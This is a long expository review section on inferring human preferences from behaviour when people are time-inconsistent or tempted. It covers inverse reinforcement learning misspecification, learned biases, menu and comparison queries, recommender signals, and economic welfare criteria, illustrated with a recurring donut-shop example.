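*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred preferences. Suppose a diner has a discount factor of 0.96. She gets 5 units of utility from going into a restaurant, nothing from the meal a step later, and nothing from going home. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.95 could explain her behaviour perfectly by inferring that she gets 955 units from going in and −1,000 from the meal, because 955 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 5. If an assistant later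 corrects the discount factor to 0.96 but keeps these utilities, the total for going in becomes 955 − 0.96 × 1,000 = −5, and the assistant will advise her to go home.

A smaller error in the discount factor would need larger utilities to produce the same reversal, but the theorem puts no limit on their size, so it applies however close the two factors are. The paper measures the difference between utility functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. If the discount factor is wrong at all, no bound below 0.5 on this difference can be guaranteed. The same holds for any error in the transition function, such as a slightly wrong estimate of how often a car skids on ice.

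The paper also criticises Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between utilities. If one person values a donut 0.01 units more than lunch and another values lunch 0.01 units more than a donut, the distance is tiny, but they want opposite things. If a third person's utilities are 100 times the first person's, the distance between those two is much larger, though they would agree about every choice.

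The alternative measure also has a weakness, because it ignores the overall size of the utilities. It treats the first two people as complete opposites, even though neither would lose more than 0.01 units by getting the other's lunch. With α = 1, one would choose lunch 49.75% of the time and the other 50.25%, and confusing them would do little harm. But the learner may not know α. If α is really 0.001, the same percentages reflect a preference of 10 units.

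The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues' assumptions rule out the alternative explanations that Skalse and Abate use to construct their examples of failure. Whether an error in the model is dangerous therefore depends partly on what other information the learner has about people's utilities. A learner that assigns very low probability to anyone valuing walking through a door at 955 units would reject the strange explanation of the diner. The 2024 paper says such restrictions might help, but only if they don't exclude the person's true utilities.

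It leaves open whether hyperbolic discounting is equally fragile. The later theorems about replacing a person's discounting, described in the previous section, suggest that it is, because they rely on the same kind of hidden alternative.

### Learning the bias from examples

A learner could try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming one that may be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

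Since behaviour alone can't separate a person's utilities from her way of planning, Shah and colleagues had to assume something. They assumed that she plans in the same way in similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions separately:

- **Known utilities.** The learner knows what she wants in some tasks. It learns how she plans from those, then uses what it has learned to infer her utilities in the others.
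- **A near-rational start.** The learner doesn't know her utilities in any task, but assumes that she plans fairly well. It starts with a model of a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the utilities together until they fit her behaviour.

They represented her planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the usual step-by-step calculation of the best route. This planner is differentiable, so a computer can work out how a small change in any part of it, or in any utility, would change the predicted actions. The learner can therefore improve either the planner or the utilities while holding the other fixed.

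The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, and seven squares in each grid had positive or negative utility. There were twelve kinds of simulated person: rational, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, each with and without softmax noise. Each learner saw behaviour on 8,000 grids. To score a learner, Shah and colleagues computed the best plan for the utilities it had inferred, then calculated that plan's true utility as a percentage of the maximum possible.

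| Learner | All twelve kinds | Sophisticated | Sophisticated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.5 | 51.5 |
| Assumes softmax | 79.7 | 77.1 | 74.5 |
| Learns the bias, known utilities | 89.5 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Learns the bias, near-rational start | 86.4 | 87.9 | 77.0 |
| Exact planner, assumes no bias | 71.9 | 96.7 | 48.0 |

Among the first four learners, which all used the neural network, learning the bias raised the average score by 7 to 10 points over assuming softmax. But the network only approximates good planning, and this lowered its scores. For a perfectly rational walker, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the network that had learned from known utilities scored 86.9%. Even for sophisticated walkers without noise, an exact planner that ignored their bias did better than a network that had learned it. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation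 lowers scores more than learning the bias raises them.

That conclusion is less clear for people who also make random errors. The exact planner's average is low because it allowed for few such errors and scored only 8.7% for a walker who was rational apart from them. An exact planner that allowed for more random errors would be a fairer comparison.

The scores also can't measure how much it matters to understand temptation. Shah said on Daniel Filan's podcast that a learner mainly had to find the square with the highest utility. A sophisticated walker detours around a smaller prize but still ends up at the best square, so a learner can find that square without understanding the detour. An assistant deciding whether to send Beth past the donut shop would need to understand temptation.

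The near-rational start was essential. Without it, the learner that adjusted the planner and the utilities together scored 2.6%, about what random utilities would score. Its score was the same for all twelve kinds of walker, which suggests that the network had learned to reproduce their behaviour without using the utilities. This is much like the explanation in which Beth wants nothing and her planner produces all her behaviour.

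Shah told Filan that he had expected known utilities to help much more than a near-rational start. Known utilities are also hard to get outside a simulation. Filan suggested that researchers could pay people in lottery tickets, because under standard theory two tickets are worth twice as much as one. This would give a learner some tasks with known utilities, but researchers would still have to assume that people plan lunch the way they plan for lottery tickets.

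By the time of the interview, Shah had a higher opinion of softmax than before. It gives every action some probability and better actions a higher probability, which he considered the most important requirements, but he still expected it to lead to wrong inferences when people make systematic mistakes. He was fairly confident that learning a utility function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work.

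### Working with a model that may be wrong

Given these results, a learner should consider several models of the person when it acts, including the less likely ones. Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that Beth's detour was an error and a 20% chance that it was a precaution. If it was an error, sending her by the long road again wastes 2 units of effort. If it was a precaution, sending her by the short road leads her to eat a donut and leaves her 10 units worse off. On average, she loses 1.6 units by the long road and 2 by the short road, so the assistant should suggest the long road even though it thinks a precaution is unlikely.

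The candidate models don't have to be exact, since Chan and colleagues found that a rough model of the right bias is often much better than none. But some errors are worse than others. In Shah and colleagues' tests, wrongly assuming softmax noise in a rational walker reduced the score from 87% to 74%, while wrongly assuming perfect planning in a noisy one reduced it from 91% to 9%. Peysakhovich's two learners showed a similar asymmetry, since only one still got the order of preferences right when given the other's data. When researchers can't tell which model is right, they can run simulations like these to find out which would do less harm if it were wrong.

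A learner should also avoid becoming too confident. It can give each observation less weight by raising the observation's probability to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the softmax learner that watched Carla would still give the truth a 35% chance after three walks to the kiosk, instead of 0.25%. After 30 walks it would also be down to 0.25%, so this gives people more time to notice the mistake but doesn't correct it.

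Leaving the doubtful parts of the model open is usually more useful. If Beth's discount rate k is uncertain, the learner should infer her utilities for a range of values of k and keep all the results. Its estimate of how much she likes the cafe will then stay wide however often she takes the same detour, and can narrow only when she makes a choice that depends on k.

Researchers can test a model further by using it to predict choices that the learner hasn't seen. These checks are most useful when the candidate models make different predictions, such as when a shortcut becomes available to the person with the boring task. Steinhardt and Evans similarly suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the person's utilities.

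Testing a learner's predictions in a new situation doesn't always reveal that its inferred utilities are wrong. Shah and colleagues tested their learners on new grids with the same utilities but different walls. The learner without a near-rational start predicted sophisticated walkers' actions correctly 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the same learner with that start. It predicted these actions better than any of their other learners, yet the utilities it inferred were almost worthless. Its planner had adapted to the walkers' behaviour so well that it could predict their actions on new grids without an accurate estimate of what they wanted.

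Even a much wider range of tests can fail to expose a wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if someone invented an addiction treatment that always worked, perhaps because he denies that smoking harms him or thinks he would start again anyway. A model in which Bob values smoking would correctly predict this and his choices in many other situations, but could still be wrong about what he values.

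## Evidence beyond the observed route

Bob's smoking can't show whether he values cigarettes, but he could say that he wants to quit, or ask a friend to lock his cigarettes away. Temptation affects such statements and requests differently than it affects his smoking. A learner that accounts for this difference can use them to choose between explanations that fit his smoking equally well.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe for using such evidence. They treat each piece of it as a choice from a set of options. The learner needs to know what the options were and what each one stands for. A grounding function, ψ, supplies the second part by translating each option into behaviour whose utility the learner can calculate. The probability of choosing option c then follows the softmax formula:

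P(c | U) ∝ exp(α · U(ψ(c)))

| Evidence | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route the person could take | The route itself |
| Comparison | Two routes or outcomes | The one she picks |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off or leave it running | Staying put, or carrying on with its plan |
| Instruction | Everything she might have said | Any behaviour that fits her words |

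The options a person passes over matter as much as the one she takes. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, someone tells a robot not to go into the water. The robot could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still. A learner that considers the other possible instructions will infer that the speaker wants the robot to go somewhere by a dry route.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, points out that this framework doesn't distinguish what people want on reflection from what they want in the moment. A dieter hides cookies at the back of a cupboard but occasionally eats some. A robot that took each lapse as a sign of what the dieter wanted might try to help by moving the cookies to the kitchen table. To avoid this, the robot has to infer which of the dieter's preferences controlled each choice.

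### Choosing before the temptation arrives

A choice made well in advance is less affected by temptation, because even a hyperbolic discounter then ranks her options almost as if she didn't discount the future.

Binding choices made in advance can distinguish two people who behave identically on the street. One of the earlier diners got effort followed by pleasure from a restaurant (−4, then 10), and the other got pleasure followed by regret (4, then −6). With k = 1, going in was worth 1 to each from the street. If they must instead decide ten steps ahead whether to make a binding booking, going in is worth −4/11 + 10/12 = 0.47 to the first diner, who books, and 4/11 − 6/12 = −0.14 to the second, who declines. The learner still has to assume that booking has no utility of its own, since a dislike of making bookings could also explain declining.

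In this model, an early choice is less biased but can be noisier. Suppose Beth can make a binding choice between a donut and lunch by the short road, with the original payoffs and α = 10. One step before the shop, she picks the donut 84% of the time, so a choice at that point comes too late to avoid the bias. At the start of her walk, she picks lunch more than 99% of the time. A hundred steps before that, she picks lunch only 71% of the time, because discounting has shrunk both values so much that random error often determines her choice.

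Early choices can also be aspirational, especially when they don't commit the person to anything. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them joined Netflix when it still mailed DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, and returned it unwatched four months later. They also cite Milkman and colleagues, who found a similar gap at the rental service Quickflix between the films people queued and the order in which they watched them.

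The author later watched the film on a 15-hour flight with little else to do, so the wish to see it seems to have been real but too weak to compete with the alternatives at home. Without that evidence, a learner could conclude that the author never really wanted to see it. Adding a film to a queue shows that a person would like to have seen it, but not what she would give up to watch it.

### Asking about menus

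Milli uses Gul and Pesendorfer's model to work out what a learner can infer about someone who calmly picks a menu and later picks an item from it while facing temptation. As before, u is an item's value on its own, v is how tempting it is, and she picks the item with the highest u + v. The learner aims to infer her ranking of menus, because she chooses a menu before temptation affects her.

Watching what she eats can't reveal this ranking. Consider two women who both choose the donut when they can have either the donut or the cafe's lunch:

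| | Lunch: u | Lunch: v | Donut: u | Donut: v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Second woman | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

For both, lunch has a total of 10 and the donut has a total of 12. The first woman wants lunch and gives in to the donut. The second wants the donut and has to resist lunch to get it. Milli proves that every record of such choices has an explanation like this, in which the person's ranking of single items is exactly reversed. (The proof as printed has a sign the wrong way round, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but correcting the sign gives the result.)

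Questions about menus do separate the two women. The first woman values a menu with only lunch at 10, one with only the donut at 0, and one with both at 12 − 12 = 0. The second values them at 0, 10 and 12 − 10 = 2. More generally, if someone prefers the lunch-only menu to the donut-only menu, her ranking of all three shows what she expects to happen:

| Ranking of menus | From the menu with both, she picks | More tempting item |
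|---|---|---|
| Lunch only, then both, then donut only | Lunch, with effort | Donut |
| Lunch only, then both and donut only tied | Donut | Donut |
| Lunch only and both tied, then donut only | Lunch, with no effort | Lunch |

For someone who prefers the donut-only menu, the same three patterns apply with lunch and donut swapped.

The learner can therefore use two menu comparisons to find out which of two items she would pick and which tempts her more. Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus, but in this model a menu's value depends only on the item she would pick and the most tempting item, so there are at most 55 different values. The learner can rank the dishes by u + v and by v, group the menus that have the same pick and the same most tempting item, and sort the groups. This takes fewer than 400 questions for ten dishes. For n dishes, the number of questions grows in proportion to n² log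 n, or n log n if an approximate ranking will do.

An assistant may need only comparisons between single-item menus. A menu with one item is worth exactly u, so these comparisons show what she would choose for herself if she could commit to it. Sorting ten dishes this way takes at most 25 questions. The longer procedure also shows when adding a second dish to the menu would make her worse off, which helps the assistant decide how much to protect her.

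The proofs assume that she values menus according to Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. Many of Toussaert's participants ranked menus in ways that the formula rules out, and Milli's procedure has no rule for interpreting those rankings.

They also assume that she answers without error and that no two dishes tie in u, v or u + v. But the procedure relies on ties between menus. If the first woman reported even a slight preference for the menu with both items over the donut alone, the learner would move her from the second row of the table to the first and conclude that she could resist the donut.

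Finally, she must be sophisticated. Alice is naive. She expects to choose lunch, so she would answer as if having both items were no worse than having only lunch. That puts her in the third row, and the learner would infer that sending her past the donut shop does no harm. Her single-item answers would still correctly show that she prefers lunch, but none of her answers would show that she needs help choosing it.

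### When a comparison tells more than a demonstration

A comparison requires less of a person than a demonstration. Carla could never see the kiosk and the cafe at once, so her walks couldn't show which she liked more. If someone offers her a cup of coffee from each, she can choose without planning a route.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied how much this matters when people make many errors. Their learners had to infer the utilities of coloured squares on small grids, choosing from 1,000 candidate utility functions. The learners used demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and "e-stops", in which the person decides when to halt a robot.

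Researchers often assume the same α, typically 1, for every kind of evidence. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated α from a calibration phase, in which the person pursued utilities that the learner already knew. They used four sets of utilities and collected five responses for each. The learner then inferred unknown utilities from five new responses.

When the simulated people made many errors, the learner with an estimated α did much better than one that assumed α = 1, and about as well as one given the true value. Setting α too high did more harm than setting it too low. If a person mistakenly picks an option worth 2 units less to her than the alternative, a learner that assumes α = 1 gives this mistake a probability of 12% under her true utilities. With α = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake can lead the learner to reject her true utilities.

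Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when the person makes few errors, but less informative when she makes many, even if α is the same for both types of feedback. Demonstrations usually seem more informative because the person is choosing from every possible route.

Suppose a learner wants to know which of two restaurants a woman prefers. Her favourite is worth 1 unit, while the other restaurant and 98 other places in town are each worth 0. With α = 1, she goes to one of the two restaurants on only about one walk in 27, and the rest of her walks don't help answer the question. If the learner asks her to compare the two, every answer is relevant, and she names her favourite 73% of the time. But if she hardly ever made mistakes and any of the 100 places might be her favourite, one walk would identify it, while a comparison would only show which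 of two places she liked more.

The right α also matters for choosing what to ask. In one simulation, α was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for e-stops and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed α was 1 for all three chose worse questions because it underestimated how reliable comparisons were.

Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of utilities. The researchers had added slippery controls to make demonstrations hard. Estimating α improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating α helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. With so few people and deliberately difficult demonstrations, the study shows that the effect can occur with real users, but not how common it is.

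These results are mainly about noise. Estimating α also helped when Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, or people who judged an experience by its best moment, though usually less than knowing the true bias did. It didn't help when they simulated optimistic people. It wouldn't help with the smoker either, because her craving isn't random error. Calibration might even mislead the learner about her. Coloured squares on a grid don't cause cravings, so she could seem very reliable in the calibration task and still give in when she craves a cigarette.

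Temptation can affect Beth's answer to a comparison as much as it affects the route she walks. If someone holds out a donut and a salad and asks which she wants now, her answer will reflect u + v, so the question has to be about an outcome she can't have immediately.

### What people say they want

People can tell us things that no route could show, such as "I want to stop wanting this". Saying something also takes little willpower, so a smoker can say he wants to quit on a day when he smokes twenty cigarettes. But because this is so easy to say, it is weak evidence of what he would give up to quit.

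Jeon and colleagues' formula assumes that a person chooses her words for the behaviour they will lead to, but she may also want to impress the listener. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of patients who want to change their diet tell their doctor so. If only 5% of the other patients said the same, the statement would multiply the odds that a patient wants to change by 19. If 40% of them said it to please the doctor, it would multiply the odds by only 2.4. A learner that used 19 when the correct figure was 2.4 would be far too confident. Asking again in the same surgery wouldn't help, because the same motive would affect the second answer.

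A different kind of evidence could help because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason. For example, a patient who says she wants to change might also pay to have sweets removed from her office, which means she has given something up for that change. Her statement and her payment could still both mislead if her employer is watching.

### Clicks, ratings and "see less often"

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see, have an enormous record of what people do but far fewer statements of what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these systems to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips. The host might refill it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

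In their model, an impulsive system 1 makes the user continue whenever a video hooks her, which happens with probability p. Otherwise a reflective system 2 decides whether to stay. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. A video she wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth W to her elsewhere. The averages for each visit are:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

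net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The second term in each line comes from videos she watches after she has had enough. With q = 0.8, v = 3 and W = 1, she wants five videos a visit:

| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos watched | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would be worth −1.5, so she stays away. A platform that measured only viewing time would see steady improvement until she quit.

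More viewing can be a good sign. If only q rises, the user watches more because she wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most-watched content isn't the best for her, either it is more likely to hook her than the best content, or it takes longer to satisfy her and has a lower value per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

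To tell these cases apart, a platform can ask people how long they wanted to stay. If the user in the table wanted five videos and watched 14, the nine extra imply that p is 0.9. Optional break reminders also provide evidence. Someone who adds them to her feed is taking a precaution, like Beth on the long road, and if she often leaves when one appears, she had probably already seen enough. The model is theoretical, and it assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones.

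Return visits are another source of evidence, because a person usually decides to come back when the last video is no longer in front of her. Anwar and colleagues describe Agarwal and colleagues' work on "System-2 recommenders", which uses the probability that a person returns as a sign of lasting satisfaction. This should work for someone who is tempted only once she starts watching, but it would fail for a habit like smoking, where craving brings the person back.

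Milli used a more direct signal on Twitter, where people could click "See less often" on a tweet. The method assumes that people don't value tweets they dismiss this way. It uses this signal, which Milli calls an anchor, to work out how much every other action reveals about value.

For instance, suppose people click on 10% of all tweets and on 9% of those they don't value, but retweet 1% of all tweets and only 0.1% of those they don't value. By Bayes' rule, they must value at least 90% of the tweets they retweet, but the same calculation shows only that they value at least 10% of the tweets they click on. These rates are invented, but when applied to data from millions of users, Milli's model did rank retweets as stronger evidence of value than replies, and replies as stronger evidence than clicks.

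In this example, the learner would estimate the rates for unvalued tweets from the dismissed ones, which works only if the two groups are alike. Temptation could make them differ, because people may dismiss tweets that annoy them but rarely dismiss the ones that keep them scrolling, even if they later regret the time spent. The learner would then learn to recognize irritation but could still treat temptation as value.

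Anwar and colleagues combine clicks with ratings instead. They assume that each film offers a person some lasting value, which they call enrichment, and some temptation. Both affect her choices and her ratings, but enrichment counts for more when she rates a film than when she chooses one, because rating takes more reflection.

Suppose her choices give enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75, and her ratings reverse those weights. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 0 has a choice score of 2 and a rating score of 6. A reality show with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 6 has a choice score of 5 and a rating score of 3. She therefore watches the reality show but rates the documentary higher. With these weights, enrichment is (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2, which correctly gives 8 for the documentary and 2 for the reality show.

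This formula also magnifies any dishonesty in the ratings. If she adds 2 points to her rating of the documentary because she thinks she ought to like it, its estimated enrichment rises by 3. The weights can't be worked out from the two scores for a single film, so the method has to estimate them from patterns across many people and films.

Even if the system's estimates are right, recommending the most enriching film may not help, because she might ignore it. Suppose she would watch the documentary 10% of the time and a popular science show, with an enrichment of 5, 70% of the time. If she would otherwise gamble online, which is worth 1, recommending the documentary gives her 1.7 on average and recommending the science show gives her 3.8. If she would otherwise study for an exam, which is worth 10, the averages are 9.8 for the documentary and 6.5 for the science show. In that case the system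 should recommend the documentary, because she will probably ignore it and study.

Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the best single recommendation in each round is optimal if the platform knows all these quantities except which alternative is available at the time. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their method beat recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone. It also did best in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people turned down, so the researchers simulated the clicks, assumed ratings reflected only enrichment, and scored each method using their own model's estimates. The test shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

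Evidence from real users is harder to get. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which people were more satisfied, and felt fewer negative emotions, when political tweets came from a feed based on their stated preferences instead of their engagement. That supports the idea that clicks don't reflect everything people care about. But people also reported their own satisfaction, so some may have given the answer they thought they should.

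## Whether the tempted wish or the considered wish should count

Suppose an assistant has a perfect model of Beth, including her utilities, her discount constant k and her foresight. It correctly predicts that she will prefer lunch to a donut at the start of her walk, by 1.19 to 0.50, and a donut to lunch at the shop door, by 5 to 1.67. The assistant can't learn which preference to serve from more data, because both predictions are right. If it treats the preference at the door as an error, it is judging what is good for her.

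Two requests serve as a test. On Monday, Beth asks the assistant for directions as she starts her walk. On Tuesday, a bus drops her outside the donut shop, and she asks the assistant to order her a donut.

Monday's request is easier than Tuesday's, where the two standards conflict. On Monday, Beth ranks the long road first among the plans she would actually follow. A ranking that ignores delay also favours it, since lunch then totals 10 and the donut 0. The assistant should suggest the long road by either standard.

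### The case for the considered wish

Economists often judge the welfare of people with a present bias by what they would want without it. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe this as the long-run criterion in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. One argument for it is that only the donut's distance changes as Beth approaches. It tastes the same and she will regret it just as much. From two or more steps away she always prefers lunch, and one step after eating the donut she has only the regret left. By this standard, the assistant should try to get her to lunch on Tuesday too.

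But a wish formed in advance can also depend on a passing state. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. An assistant trying to serve a worker's considered wish would have to decide whether the choice she made after lunch or the one she made in the late afternoon better reflected it.

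Peysakhovich offers a different reason for siding with the considered wish. With a hyperbolic model, we have to decide which period's self we care about. The impulsive and reflective systems, however, are both present in every period, so we can judge any intervention by the reflective system's utility. As Peysakhovich acknowledges, this works only if we assume that the reflective system's utility is the person's true utility, which is the point in dispute.

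Even with that assumption, we have to decide whether the effort of resisting counts. In the earlier example, passing the shop took Beth 6 units of effort, which left the short road worth 4 to her. The long road was worth 8, so the assistant should suggest the long one. If we leave out the effort, lunch by the short road is worth 10, and the assistant should suggest the short road instead.

Whether the assistant counts the effort of resisting temptation can also reverse what it should do on Tuesday. Suppose resisting the donut would take 12 units of effort. If the assistant counts that effort, lunch is worth 10 − 12 = −2 and the donut 0, so it should order the donut. An assistant that counts only the reflective utility of the food should try to talk her out of the donut.

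### Giving the Beth at the door a say

Some people would argue that Beth can properly appreciate a donut only when it is in front of her, and that from a distance she thinks about it too abstractly. Others would argue that distance protects her from lapses of self-control. Bernheim and Rangel set out both views and conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

One response is the multi-self Pareto criterion, which treats Beth at each moment as a separate self and counts a change as an improvement only if it makes at least one self better off and none worse off. It can't rank lunch and the donut on Tuesday, because the Beth who set out would prefer lunch and the Beth at the door prefers the donut. On Monday, it isn't even clear which selves should count, since on the long road Beth never reaches the door.

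Some strange plans also satisfy the criterion. Economists usually assume that each self cares only about the present and future. Suppose someone has a week's food and saves all of it for Sunday. Any other plan would leave less for Sunday's self, who doesn't care about earlier days, so no other plan counts as an improvement. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this problem remains even if the person has no present bias.

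### Counting choices unless the person was confused

Bernheim and Rangel propose working directly with choices, without asking what utility lies behind them. In their framework, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They treat the time of choosing as a condition that may affect the choice but isn't part of the option. Beth sometimes chooses lunch over the donut and sometimes the reverse, so neither is unambiguously better.

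This standard gives fewer answers than the long-run criterion, but its rankings never form a cycle, so an assistant can't lead Beth through a series of supposed improvements back to where she began. It also gives at least as many answers as any other standard that never overrules a choice.

For the economists' version of present bias, with a weight of βδ^d on an outcome at delay d, Bernheim and Rangel worked out exactly when there is an answer. They assume that the person correctly foresees his later choices. Option A is unambiguously better than option B if A's value, calculated with the harsher weight (βδ)^d, is greater than B's value with the ordinary weight. The earlier choice of films, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, shows how this works:

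| Film | Utility | Value with ordinary weight | Value with harsher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK film today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Good film next week | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Great film in two weeks | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The OK film is unambiguously better than the good one, because 6 is greater than 5. The great film isn't comparable with either. The long-run criterion would instead rank the great film first and the OK film last.

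The answer also depends on which choices we count. If we included choices made a week earlier, the OK film would no longer be unambiguously better, because at that point he would have preferred the good film by 5 to 3.

To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. They count a choice as a mistake if the person misperceives her options and chooses differently when she perceives them correctly. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody would infer that they want a car to hit them.

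This definition treats Alice and Beth differently. On Monday, Alice asks for the short road because she expects it to lead to lunch. She is wrong, so the assistant can discount her request and tell her what usually happens at the donut shop. On Tuesday, Beth knows exactly what a donut will do for her. Unless the assistant has evidence that being near donuts makes her misjudge the facts, it has no reason to call her request a mistake.

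The smoker may be a different case. Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience findings that repeated use of an addictive substance damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when the person sees things associated with the substance. If they are right, her choices when she smells smoke should count for less than the commitments she makes elsewhere.

Beth could try to settle the question by telling the assistant on Monday to refuse her any donuts on Tuesday. Bernheim and Rangel reply that she would have to give that instruction before reaching the door. It would be another choice made at a distance, so it can't be neutral evidence on whether choices made at a distance or choices made at the door should count. Her detour is also a choice made at a distance. It shows that when she sets out she wants to avoid the donut, but not that this wish should take priority.

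The instruction could still matter as permission to refuse. If Beth has asked the assistant to refuse, it can keep their agreement without deciding which of her wishes is the true one. If she hasn't, it should probably order the donut, perhaps after reminding her about lunch, because she understands what she is asking for and the harm is small.

### Whether there is a consistent person to recover

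Infante and colleagues doubt that people have consistent preferences beneath their weaknesses. If they are right, all these standards are harder to apply to Beth. They call the attempt to work out what someone would choose without errors "preference purification", and argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. An IRL system that infers Beth's utilities and then removes her hyperbolic discounting does something very similar.

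When someone's choices are inconsistent, we can't tell from the choices alone which one is wrong. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

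Their main argument uses an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But reasoning may not settle how he should weigh one against the other. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does.

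The argument also applies to Beth. Perfect self-control would let her carry out a decision to have lunch, but she would still have to decide whether to have it.

Infante and colleagues also challenge the assumption that the reflective system has a complete set of preferences. If it evolved later, to help the automatic system with difficult problems, there is no obvious reason to expect it to make consistent decisions on its own. They accept that a two-system model may be reasonable for drug users who keep trying to quit, or former users who avoid reminders of the drug. Beth's detour is closer to those cases than to Joe's choice of cake, so their criticism applies less to her than to someone whose preferences merely vary.

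*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification on the basis of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. This defence doesn't require a hidden rational agent. But Beth could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either her wish for the donut or her wish to avoid it, so consistency alone is no reason to favour lunch.

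Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice that they call regularisation. A doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient might adjust the patient's inconsistent survey answers to fit a standard model of choice. The doctor needn't claim that the patient held the adjusted preferences all along. An assistant could likewise adopt the long-run criterion as a working rule that Beth can inspect and reject.

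They also mention Sugden's opportunity criterion, which values people's opportunities to choose whether or not their preferences are consistent. An assistant that followed it would show Beth both roads on Monday and order the donut on Tuesday.

### Why unlimited data would not settle it

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. For Beth, the table would include what she would do at the door on any possible day, and what she would say if asked about it. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and thinks it is still wide open.

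To do better than Beth, the learner would have to know which of her decisions to discard. The table already predicts everything she does, but it doesn't mark which decisions are good and which are bad. Researchers therefore can't improve on it in their usual way, by making a model's predictions more accurate.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a learner needs normative assumptions supports this conclusion. Christiano suggests that good assumptions will be hard to find, because people aren't rational agents with some noise added, and describing how they depart from rationality may be as hard as describing their behaviour in full. He also suggests that if the brain is optimising anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which isn't what people want an assistant to pursue for them.

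He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but not for tasks such as designing a city. But a simple model fails even in a seemingly narrow domain like lunch once Beth wants different things at different distances.

One reply is to give easy decisions more weight than hard ones. Suppose a woman refuses to shoot herself in the foot. Someone then threatens to shoot her in the foot unless she says whether the millionth digit of pi is even, and she guesses wrong. A learner that accounts for how much she can compute will infer that she wants to keep her foot and couldn't work out the digit. This helps with limits of computation, but it doesn't help with temptation in the donut case, because choosing between a donut and lunch is easy both at the start and at the door.

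Another reply is to use the table to work out what Beth would conclude if she had more information and more time to think. The learner would then not need to model every mistake separately. But someone would have to decide what information she gets, in what order, and when she has thought long enough. The procedure also favours the considered wish from the outset, since Beth would do her thinking away from the donut. And like SuperReasoner, she might never reach a conclusion.

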